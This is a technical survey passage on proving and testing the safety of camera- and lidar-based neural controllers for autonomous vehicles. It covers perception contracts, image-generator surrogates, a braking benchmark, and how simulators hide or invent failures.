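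They can allow for small perception errors in a similar way if they know how large the errors can be. Suppose the software measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 19 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², the front car stops in 36 m instead of 40 m, so the ego vehicle needs another 4 m of following distance. If the measured position could also be wrong by 2 m, it needs 6 m more in total. Finding error limits for a camera requires a model of how its images vary with the state of the traffic.

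Extra distance cannot compensate for a car that is missing from the list. In the running example, if the detector misses the stationary car, the controller's input describes an empty lane. The network may then accelerate towards the car, and a run-time check that uses the same input will allow this.

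## What can be proved when the controller sees through a camera?

When a controller's input is a list of positions, a verifier can check every gap from 0 to 90 m because the gap is one of the network's inputs. A camera-based controller receives pixels instead, so the verifier must know which images the camera could record at each gap, and nobody has a formula for that. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead. Even at that fixed distance, the image varies with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else in view.

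The verifier cannot check every possible image. There are about $10^{2466}$ possible greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, and almost all of them are noise for which no action is correct. Checking only recorded images is a form of testing and does not prove how the controller will respond to other images. A proof therefore needs a model of the camera and the scene, and it applies to the real vehicle only as far as that model is accurate. Researchers can derive such a model from geometry for a few highly structured scenes, such as a runway seen from a landing aircraft. For other scenes, they have to learn it from data.

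### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

One approach leaves out the images and models only the perception network's errors. Engineers collect images for which they know the true state, run the network on them and count the results in a confusion matrix. Let $C(s,y)$ be the number of images from state $s$ for which the network estimated $y$. The model assumes that in state $s$, the network will produce the estimate $y$ with probability:

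$$\alpha(s)(y) = \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}$$

If the controller responds to $y$ with the action $g(y)$, and $f$ gives the next state, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum over all estimates that lead there:

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y:\; f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s)(y)$$

The model of the vehicle is now a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of a collision. The method works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyze their internals. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the images.

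Using a single confusion matrix for all distances can greatly underestimate the danger. SparseDrive missed the other car in 3.7 per cent of views between 5 and 35 m, but in 28.2 per cent of those beyond 25 m. Suppose the ego vehicle must detect a car in one of the first two frames after it comes within 35 m. If misses are independent, the average rate gives a 0.14 per cent chance of missing it in both frames, while the rate for that distance gives 8 per cent. Mitra and colleagues describe confusion matrices that depend on distance, which researchers have used to analyse a car approaching a pedestrian in a city.

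Lighting causes a similar problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) stud
ies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. The researchers built a separate matrix for each condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 time steps. They assumed at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft started on the line and pointed along it.

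| Light | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix gives a figure ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness. It also implies that the light changes at random at every step, so in the model a bad estimate in the dark is often followed by a good one. Separate matrices avoid that mistake, but within each condition each estimate is still independent of the last, so the model underestimates the chance of several misses in a row.

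To combine conditions, Watson and colleagues summarise each stretch of driving with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. For each starting state, $A$ gives the probability of ending in each other state without an accident, and $b$ gives the probability of an accident. Two stretches in sequence have the summary:

$$(A_1, b_1)\,;\,(A_2, b_2) = (A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1b_2)$$

The second part adds the risk in the first stretch to the risk in the second, which is weighted by where the vehicle is likely to be when that stretch begins. Engineers can calculate each summary once and then combine the summaries in any order.

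If nobody knows the order in advance, a simpler bound applies. Suppose the accident probability in every stretch is at most $\varepsilon$ for a given range of starting conditions, and the vehicle always finishes the stretch within that range. The accident probability over $k$ stretches is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, the bound for 100 stretches is 63 per cent. Keeping the bound to 1 per cent over 1,000 stretches requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000. Showing that the accident rate is this low takes a lot of data, and some researchers also calculate confidence intervals for the probabilities.

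Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model race car that uses lidar on a track with no other vehicles. The highest probability of hitting a wall or running out of time was 34 per cent over four left turns and 7 per cent over four right turns. They assumed that the controller always has correct information about which kind of turn it is in.

### A contract between perception and control

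A perception contract is a bound on how far the perceived state may differ from the true one. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever perception stays within the bound, and separately gather evidence that it does.

In the running example, the controller must respond by the time the true gap $d$ has fallen to 90 m. Suppose the contract requires the estimated gap $\hat d$ to be within 10 per cent of the true one:

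$$0.9\,d \le \hat d \le 1.1\,d$$

At a true gap of 90 m, the estimate may be as high as 99 m, so the controller must brake at any estimate of 99 m or less. Because the estimate is the controller's input, a verifier can check this as it would for a controller given true positions, only extending the range from 90 m to 99 m. The extra margin makes the vehicle brake earlier than necessary when the estimate is low. A car 110 m away may appear to be 99 m away, and the controller will then brake 20 m too soon.

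The contract must also limit missed detections, because the controller gets no estimate for a car the detector misses. Suppose the contract allows up to three missed frames in a row at ten frames a second. The vehicle may then travel another 9 m before the controller receives an estimate, so the controller must be ready to brake at a true gap of 99 m, and therefore at any estimate up to 108.9 m. In the running example, the van hides the car until it is 90 m away, so if the detector then misses three frames, no threshold can prevent the collision.

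A contract can allow different errors in different states. An error limit of 9 m at every distance would give the same 99 m threshold for the stationary car. But it would also let a car 10 m ahead appear anywhere from 1 to 19 m away, so the controller could not follow closely in slow traffic. Mitra and colleagues describe contracts written as formulas, decision trees and small neural networks, which can set tighter limits where perception is more accurate. Researchers have used contracts to analyse automated aircraft landing, as well as lane keeping in simulated vehicles and agricultural robots.

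The evidence that perception meets the contract is the weak point. A network verifier cannot prove that it does, because the contract compares the estimate with the true gap, which is not an input to the perception network. Engineers have to rely on images labelled with the true gap. If 3,000 independent images contain no violation, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1 per cent. At ten images a second, perception could still violate the contract every 100 seconds on average.

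The contract may not cover all the data used to create it. In some of the work that Mitra and colleagues survey, researchers require the contract to be strict enough for the safety proof, then make it fit as much of the data as possible. Any estimates that still fall outside it are evidence against the assumption the proof depends on. One remedy is to narrow the range of conditions until the contract fits the data and is still strict enough for the proof. Researchers did this for automated landing to find a safe range of ambient light and sun angles.

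### Working out what perception must achieve

Engineers can have a program derive the requirement instead of proposing a contract and testing whether it is strict enough. The program first assumes that the perception network may produce any estimate in any state. It then works out which sequences of estimates keep the vehicle safe. This requirement is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only the sequences that could lead to an accident.

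Suppose perception reports either "car" or "clear" ten times a second, and the stationary car comes into view at 110 m instead of 90 m. The vehicle has 20 m to spare and travels 3 m between reports, so it can stop in time if the first six reports are wrong, but not if the first seven are. If a later "clear" report would release the brakes, the number of errors the vehicle can tolerate also depends on when they occur. Unlike a single error rate, a derived assumption can include all these cases.

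Engineers can use the assumption to set a requirement before training a network or to choose tests for an existing one. The derivation uses no images and no particular network, so the guarantee, like a contract's, holds only if the network satisfies the assumption. The derivation also assumes that perception always makes the worst permitted error, which can lead to a requirement that no real network meets. A related tool, PACTI, lets the engineer set a minimum probability of meeting the requirement instead. The case study that Mitra and colleagues list for derived assumptions is again an aircraft following a centreline.

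### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A verifier can examine what the network does with images by replacing the camera and the scene with a small model called a perception surrogate. The surrogate generates an image from the state, such as the gap to the car ahead, and usually a few extra numbers called latents, which change the image without changing the state. The verifier joins the surrogate to the controller to form one network with only a few inputs, then bounds that network's outputs over a range of gaps and latents. The requirement about every image of a car 5 m ahead becomes a requirement about every image the surrogate can generate for a gap of 5 m.

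Cai and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), as Sydney Katz and others had done for a taxiing aircraft in 2022. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the other network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The verifier uses only the generator and allows its latent inputs to take any value in their range at every step, so the proof covers long runs of difficult images and does not assume that errors are independent. The proof's main weakness is its assumption that the generator can produce every image that matters.

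### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues introduced a benchmark that resembles the running example but covers shorter distances. A vehicle approaches a stationary car from up to 60 m away, at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, the controller receives a 32 by 32 pixel image and the vehicle's true speed, and sets the braking force. The researchers divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. To prove a cell safe, the verifier must show that a vehicle starting from any state in the cell stops before reaching the car, for every image the surrogate can generate.

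Cai and colleagues' first attempt could not prove any cell safe, even with the vehicle almost stationary and 60 m from the car. At 0.3 m/s the vehicle moves 1.5 cm between decisions, but the verifier rounded the possible positions up to whole cells, which brought the nearest one 60 cm closer to the car each time. After about 100 decisions, or five seconds, the calculated positions included a collision. The researchers reduced this error by joining three consecutive decisions into one large network and rounding only after the third. They then proved 2,669 cells safe, while simulations found crashes in another 3,463. The remaining 3,868 cells, or 38.7 per cent, stayed undecided.

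A controller that made decisions less often was easier to verify, because the vehicle moved further between decisions and the rounding mattered less. The share of undecided cells was 7.4 per cent at ten decisions a second and 3.5 per cent at five. But deciding less often was also slightly more dangerous, as the number of cells with a crash rose by 1.7 per cent at ten decisions a second and 4.4 per cent at five.

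In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since used the same GAN to analyse the whole greyscale benchmark at 20 decisions a second. For every cell, they either proved it safe or found a crash from at least one state in it.

| | Cai and colleagues, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, colour |
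|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | GAN | same GAN | world model |
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells shown unsafe | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

They first ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to look for crashes. For cells without one, they calculated the reachable states forwards in time, splitting a cell into smaller pieces if the result was too loose. This proved 2,759 cells safe, all of which the earlier method had left undecided. For nearly all the others, they also worked backwards from the collision. If none of the states the vehicle could reach by some intermediate moment can lead to a collision, the verifier can stop there. This settled another 3,774 cells, including the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe.

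Cells that the earlier method had left undecided took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. The 374 hours for that method are not directly comparable because Cai and colleagues did not specify their hardware.

Most of the unsafe cells are not evidence of a bad controller. Under Akinwande and colleagues' braking values, the vehicle can slow at no more than 7.9 m/s². By a rough calculation, even full braking would be too late in about 32 per cent of the starting states, so around nine in ten of the unsafe cells contain crashes that no controller could prevent.

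Many of the safe cells are equally uninformative. The simulated vehicle slows at 2.5 m/s² without braking, much faster than an ordinary car does when coasting. It would stop in time from about 39 per cent of the starting states even if the controller never braked. The controller's decisions therefore affect the result in only about 30 per cent of the states. In those states, the controller did nearly as well as full braking would have.

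### The colour version

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network that learns to generate what a sensor would record in a given state. They recorded 240 simulated drives, trained the model on 150 and kept the rest for validation and testing. The world model has about 29,000 parameters. The benchmark's colour GAN has 3.86 million, which made it too large for them to verify in the memory of an H100, a data-centre GPU.

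The world model has one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. An engineer can therefore tell which conditions a proof over that range covers. The greyscale GAN has four latents, each limited to between –0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can say what range of weather or lighting those limits represent.

The verifier resolved 82 per cent of the cells in the colour benchmark, proving 47 per cent safe and showing 35 per cent to be unsafe. Almost all of the other cells had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as difficult as the hardest greyscale ones. Cai and colleagues had already resolved 92 per cent of a colour version, but with the controller making only ten decisions a second.

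These colour proofs apply to a simpler perception network than the benchmark's own, which uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Verifiers still compute only loose bounds on the outputs of attention networks. In a trial limited to 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. Yet the attention network estimated distances more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m. Developers who choose a network because they can verify it may therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

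### How much the images should vary

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, argue for removing latents altogether. Because latents usually have no physical meaning, any limit on them is arbitrary, and a wider limit can make the reachable set grow until it is useless. Their world model generates exactly one image for each state. They train it to make both the image $\hat I$ and the controller's response to it match those for the real image $I$:

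$$L = L_{\text{image}}(I, \hat I) + \lambda\,\big(C(\hat I) - C(I)\big)^2$$

$C$ is the controller, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This term focuses training on details that affect the controller's action but might have little effect on an average over all pixels. It also makes the surrogate specific to one controller, so if the developers updated the controller, they would have to check the surrogate again and perhaps retrain it. Akinwande and colleagues do not tune their world model to the controller.

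The deterministic model followed the original system more closely than a GAN did in tests on balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. The proofs were tighter partly because they covered less. In the running example, such a proof might show that the controller brakes for a white car at noon, but it would not apply to a dark car at dusk. Akinwande and colleagues raise this objection and address it with physical latents, without bringing back arbitrary limits. However, the proof still covers only the conditions someone chose to include, so one that varies the height of the sun does not cover rain, a dirty lens or an overturned trailer.

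### From the surrogate to a real camera

A proof about a surrogate supports conclusions about a real camera only if there is evidence that the two produce similar images, or at least lead to similar driving. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of such similarity, and they trained and evaluated their world models only on simulated images.

A similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, measured how well each surrogate reproduced images it had not been trained on. The greyscale GAN scored 0.449 and the colour world model 0.823. The only complete verification result is for the GAN, so it relies on a surrogate that reproduces the scene poorly. The comparison may somewhat favour the world model, because its training and test drives took place in the same simulated town, while the GAN's training data are unpublished.

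A surrogate could also score well on image similarity while leaving out a distant car. In an image 32 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, a car 60 m away would be less than one pixel wide. Comparing the controller's actions on real and generated images is a more relevant check, and comparing whole drives is better still, because small differences can build up.

Geng and colleagues compare whole runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding future errors from past ones. They start the original system and the surrogate system in the same randomly chosen state, let both run, and record the largest difference between them at any moment. After $k$ such pairs, they sort the differences and take the one at position:

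$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the original and surrogate systems will differ by no more than the $r$-th smallest difference in the sampled pairs on a new run from the same distribution of starting states. For a 95 per cent guarantee from 99 pairs, $r$ is 95. If the 95th smallest difference is 4 m, and the vehicle in the surrogate system always stays more than 4 m from the stationary car, the original vehicle will avoid the car with at least 95 per cent probability.

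This margin can make the proof much less useful. In the pole-balancing task, the verifier confirmed 85 per cent of the starting cells from which the system succeeded, but only 13 per cent after the researchers added the margin. For the car on the hill, the figure fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. The researchers widened only the final set of states, which suits a task of reaching a goal. To show that a vehicle never hits another, they would have to widen the set at every step.

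A 95 per cent guarantee is also far too weak for driving. To reduce the permitted failure probability to one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 pairs of runs, because it gives no finite bound with fewer. Each pair requires a run of the original system, so a very large number of tests is still needed however much is proved about the surrogate. In these experiments, the original system was a simulation. A later version of the work omits the statistical step and leaves the transfer to real systems for future research.

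### From one obstacle to traffic

The emergency-braking benchmark is much simpler than the motorway event. Its largest gap is 60 m, and a vehicle with the running example's reaction time and braking can stop within that distance only at 86 km/h or less. Each braking command also takes effect immediately, so the proof doesn't account for processing delay.

The benchmark always places one stationary car ahead, and the perception network always returns a distance to it. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a controller would miss a car or brake for one that isn't there. A controller that ignored its camera and always braked fully would pass every case that any controller could pass.

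Adding the other car's speed and sideways position would again bring the grid to 100 million cells. At the average GPU time per cell in the complete greyscale result, verifying them would take more than 10 million GPU-hours, or about 1,200 years on one GPU. This estimate assumes the time per cell stays the same, although the surrogate would need to generate more complicated images.

Verifiers can save time by dividing only the parts of the state space that need it, but this has not yet solved the problem. A later version of Geng and colleagues' work added a braking task in which brake strength and the vehicle's deceleration without braking could also vary. Their best method left 56 per cent of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds. Most of the excess in the calculated sets came from the images and the controller, not from the vehicle's motion.

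## Which failures do simulators and models hide or invent?

A simulator models the road, the other drivers, the sensors and the vehicle, and an error in any of these models can change a test's result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of such errors and distinguishes two consequences. A simulator that is easier than the road creates false confidence, because failures that would happen in reality don't appear. One that is harder, or unrealistic in some other way, creates false alarms, so engineers spend time on crashes that would never happen. A single simulator can cause both problems, even when testing two controllers on the same track.

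### Sensor data

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs with different amounts of the set-up simulated. They tested an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular controller that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

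| Controller and track | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated objects added to real sensor data | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the first track, none of the modular controller's real failures occurred in simulation, while the end-to-end controller had five failures that occurred only in simulation. Its network was trained on real images, so the simulated ones probably differed from its training data. In the other room, the end-to-end controller's failures did not appear in simulation, probably because the simulation did not reproduce the change in background. There were too few runs to estimate the failure rates precisely, but chance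 is unlikely to explain such complete reversals.

Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular controller's planner the obstacles' true positions to find out why the controller was failing. The controller then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from perception.

The same errors can affect the detection of a distant car. If the simulator draws the car with sharp edges and no glare, the controller may detect it earlier than it would on the road. In the running example, detecting the car 0.3 s too early gives the vehicle an extra 9 m to react. Visual artefacts around the car can instead delay detection.

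### Verified controllers and reflective walls

Proofs depend on sensor models too, as with the image generators that stand in for cameras. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, first released as a preprint in 2019, tested this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. A neural network steered the car through corridors using lidar, at up to about 2.4 m/s. Because the walls were straight, the researchers could calculate what the lidar should measure. A ray that meets a wall at an angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular, with the car a distance $d$ from that wall, has length:

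$$y = \frac{d}{\cos\varphi}$$

One study used a verifier to check that a car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. The verifier succeeded for 10 of 12 controllers that used 21 lidar rays, out of the 1,081 in a full scan. It almost completed the proof for a controller with 41 rays, but failed with 61.

Each of the 12 controllers then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. Of the 120 runs in each condition, 109 were safe with the surfaces covered and 72 with them exposed.

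| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

When a shiny surface deflects a laser pulse, the lidar measures open space where there is a wall, and the controller may steer into it. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces exposed. Some of these lidar faults remained even with the surfaces covered. The proofs apply only to a lidar that never misses a wall, so the crashes don't contradict them.

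Ivanov and colleagues then removed five rays at random near the turn in simulation. Four of the controllers were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of these runs. The same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten real runs with the surfaces exposed. With the missing rays added as a fault, the simulation predicted fairly well which controllers would crash, but the researchers could not train a controller to withstand the fault.

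Later work has addressed parts of this problem. Watson and colleagues included measured perception errors in their proofs, but their racing car was simulated. The 2025 model-car tests distinguished perception failures from other failures, but did not use verified controllers.

### Other drivers

Many simulations replay recorded traffic. In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, the other vehicles follow the recording whatever the controller does. Replay can produce false rear-end collisions, as it can in crash investigations, but it can also hide a dangerous manoeuvre. If another driver slowed to let in the driver who made the recording, the replayed car will slow for the controller too, even if the controller pulls out too late for a real driver to react.

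Simulated drivers that react can be too gentle, as in the highway simulator whose cars rarely braked hard. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, both at 30 m/s, and has the running example's reaction time and braking. If simulated cars never brake harder than 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of less than 2 m to avoid a crash. If real cars brake at 8 m/s², it needs about 34 m. A controller that follows at 20 m would therefore pass every simulated braking test but crash if a real car ahead braked at 8 m/s². Simulated drivers that are too aggressive cause false alarms, including crashes that no controller could avoid.

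### Brakes and time steps

Simulated brakes that are too strong hide late reactions. In simulation, the model car stopped in 12 per cent less distance than it did in reality. An error of that size in the running example would shorten the braking distance from 75 m to 66 m, so the simulated vehicle would stop in time for a car 81 m away, but the real vehicle would hit that car at 37 km/h. If the simulated brakes were too weak, the simulation would show collisions that the real vehicle would avoid.

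However, the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence about the brakes themselves. The simulated car was also moving about a third more slowly, which shortens a stop. When Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the real car with simulated sensor data, its braking distance was about 5 cm longer than the 18 cm in the fully real tests, a larger difference than the simulator's error.

The time step is the interval at which a simulator updates the world. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used a step of 0.15 s in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. A vehicle at 30 m/s travels 4.5 m in that time. If a car comes into view just after an update, the controller receives no image of it until the next update. If the real vehicle's camera captures images more often, the simulation can produce a late detection that would not happen on the road.

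Long steps also cause errors in braking distance, as they did in the highway simulator. With steps of 0.15 s, a vehicle braking from 30 m/s travels about 2.25 m too far if the simulator uses the speed at the start of each step, and stops about 2.25 m too soon if it uses the speed at the end. A simulator that checks for contact only once per step can miss a brief collision, because a car crossing at 20 m/s moves 3 m between checks. Rerunning the scenario with a step half as long is an easy way to detect such errors.

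### A clock that waits

Many simulators hide processing delay. In synchronous simulation, the simulator advances the world by one step, sends the controller new sensor data and waits for a command, which it applies in the next step. No simulated time passes while the controller computes the command, whether that takes 10 ms or 10 s. *Bench2Drive* has this design, and *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* points out that it therefore can't realistically model the effect of slow inference.

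Suppose a controller takes 0.4 s to process an image and the brakes take another 0.1 s to act. A synchronous simulation with 50 ms steps that models the brake delay has a total delay of only 0.15 s. At 30 m/s, the simulated vehicle travels 4.5 m before braking and stops within 80 m. The real vehicle travels 15 m before braking, so it would hit a car 80 m away at 39 km/h.

In asynchronous simulation, the simulated world keeps moving while the controller computes. The controller's delay therefore depends on the computer running the test, so a powerful desktop can hide failures that would occur on the vehicle's own computer, and an overloaded one can cause failures that would not occur there. A slow simulator also shortens the simulated delay. If it needs three seconds to simulate one second of driving, a 0.4 s computation takes only 0.13 s of simulated time.

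### Adding the delay back

Developers can keep the synchronous clock, which makes tests easier to repeat, and add the delay themselves. They first measure the delay, $D$, on the vehicle's computer with all the other software running. The simulator then stores the command computed from an image at simulated time $t$ and applies it at $t + D$. Until then, the vehicle follows its earlier command. If the vehicle model already includes the brakes' response time, $D$ must exclude it.

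The latency measurement has to cover more than the neural network. On a real vehicle, Huang and colleagues measured a median of 0.12 s from reading the camera to the start of inference, 1.03 s for inference and 0.34 s to process and publish the plan. A simulation that added only the inference time would leave out 0.46 s of delay, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels about 14 m.

Injected delay can change the results greatly. In Weng and Yun's *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, a camera-based controller drove urban routes in CARLA. Across several versions of its network, the collision rate ranged from 0 to 25 per cent with delays of up to 100 ms and from 83 to 100 per cent at 200 ms. Each rate comes from only 12 runs. Wang and colleagues, who developed *SWIFT*, ran 220 Bench2Drive routes three times at each delay. Their controller's Driving Score fell from 75.6 at 100 ms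 to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1,000 ms.

In both experiments, however, longer delays also meant less frequent decisions. With a delay of one second, *SWIFT* made only one decision a second. A real system that starts on a new image before finishing the last one could have the same delay and still make ten decisions a second. Developers therefore need to set the delay and the interval between decisions separately.

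They also used fixed delays, which leave out the runs of slow responses that busy scenes can cause. Drawing a delay at random for each image would make those runs too rare, so it is better to replay delay sequences measured in similar traffic.

### Hardware in the loop

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects physical hardware, such as the vehicle's computer, to a simulated world. The simulator sends sensor data at the rate the real sensors would, and the computer has to respond in real time. This can reveal delays that are hard to predict from separate measurements, such as those caused by programs competing for memory or by a processor slowing down as it heats up. The simulator must also run on time. If it delivers an image late, the controller may appear to respond more slowly than it does, so engineers need to record the simulator's timing as well as the controller's.

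The test still hides faults in anything that remains simulated. If the simulator sends finished images straight to the computer, it leaves out the camera's exposure time. Adding real brakes to the test bench would reveal braking delays but would not make the images more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" don't specify which components are real.

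Vehicle-in-the-loop testing goes further by having a real vehicle drive in response to a partly or fully virtual world, but it still may not test the vehicle's computer. In the model-car experiments, both controllers ran on a workstation and took only 15 to 20 ms to process each input, so the tests could not measure how the controllers would perform on a slower onboard computer.

### Repeated runs and second simulators

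The same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found such inconsistent results in 1 to 5 per cent of tests, depending on the definition of failure. A later study by Osikowicz and others, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially inconsistent. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the possible causes.

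If a controller crashes in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem. Testers need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. The 2022 study discarded inconsistent tests from its data, but that is risky in safety testing because scenarios in which the vehicle barely stops in time are especially likely to give varying results, and engineers need to investigate them.

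Different simulators disagree more often. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems. On average, 47 per cent of the failures they found with a single simulator also occurred in the other simulators. The figure rose to 70 per cent when they searched with two simulators and favoured scenarios that failed in both. Searching this way reduces false alarms, but it may discard a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce. Agreement is also weak evidence if the simulators share a fault. For example, if both left out reflections, the lidar racing car would appear safe in both.

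In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues compared simple and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios, using two driving systems. The simple simulators ran up to four times as fast, partly because they supplied true positions or simplified the vehicle's motion. Simple and detailed simulators gave the same result in 62 per cent of scenarios for one system and 79 per cent for the other. Most of these matching results were passes, and both simulators found a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios.

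The paper's text describes the disagreements as mostly failures that the simple simulators missed, but the rates in a footnote imply that false alarms were more common. By those rates, fewer than one in ten failures in the simple simulators also occurred in the detailed ones, and the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed ones.

The researchers also reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator. In the detailed one, 20 per cent of the emergency braking scenarios and 16 per cent of the highway driving scenarios failed. In cut-in tests, searches in the simple simulator produced no failures that recurred in CARLA, while searches in CARLA found an average of 129 each. Rechecking only the failures found in a simple simulator would therefore miss many others. But the detailed simulators were also only models, so these figures don't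 show how many of the failures would happen on a road.

### Reconstructed streets and learned world models

The NeuroNCAP crash tests use neural reconstruction, which is meant to generate more realistic sensor data from recordings of real streets. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists NVIDIA, Applied Intuition and Waabi among the companies that offer or use such tools. The accuracy of the reconstruction affects how much we can learn about real driving from NeuroNCAP's high collision rates.

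*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares UniAD's plans on real images with its plans on reconstructed images of the same drives. The test is open-loop.

| Images | Average path error | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

UniAD's plans seemed more dangerous in all four simulators than on real images. With a required minimum of 3 s, UniAD would pass on real images but fail in three of the simulators. This suggests that reconstruction tends to create false alarms, but summary figures can conceal individual cases where it hides a failure. The team that made the comparison also developed DecoupleGS, which performed best.

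Other evaluations measure how closely the vehicle's path matches a reference. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) used 50 recordings of car-following and cut-ins, and reports that the path drifted by similar amounts whether the driving software processed generated sensor data or skipped perception and used results from the real drive. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructed a real urban drive and reports that an end-to-end controller matched its real-world behavior more closely in the reconstruction than in ordinary CARLA. A small average drift is reassuring for ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the controller would miss the same car or brake as late in simulation as it did in reality.

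Learned world models can work without generating images. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the internal numerical representation that a controller's perception network would produce, based on the previous representation and a description of the scene. In one test, the researchers changed a car that had stopped at a red light so that it kept driving, and the simulation remained plausible for 5.5 s. But a plausible representation may still include a car that the real network would have missed. The simulator also works with only one perception network, so developers need to train a new simulator for each controller.

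Research on robot arms offers more direct evidence. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares controllers' success rates in reconstructed scenes with those on real robots. In one packing task, both rates peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000. A similar study of driving would test whether the controllers that crash most in reconstructed scenes also crash most on a track, and in the same scenarios.

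That evidence is scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, and 94 per cent of them describe some way of measuring or validating the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 measure more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes, and even those may not show that an error in one caused a change in another. Results from small cars also may not apply to full-size vehicles.

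Developers can make part of the missing comparison without new driving, by reconstructing real recordings in which a controller detected a car late and checking whether it detects the car equally late in the generated images. If it detects the car two frames earlier in the generated images, at ten frames a second, a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s has 6 m more in which to brake. In the running example, the vehicle stops at the car with those 6 m and hits it at 31 km/h without them. Once the controller leaves the recorded path, there are no real images to compare. To check the rest of its response, developers need to repeat the scenario on a track, with a soft target in place of the other car.

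## Can a safety monitor in the car catch what verification missed?

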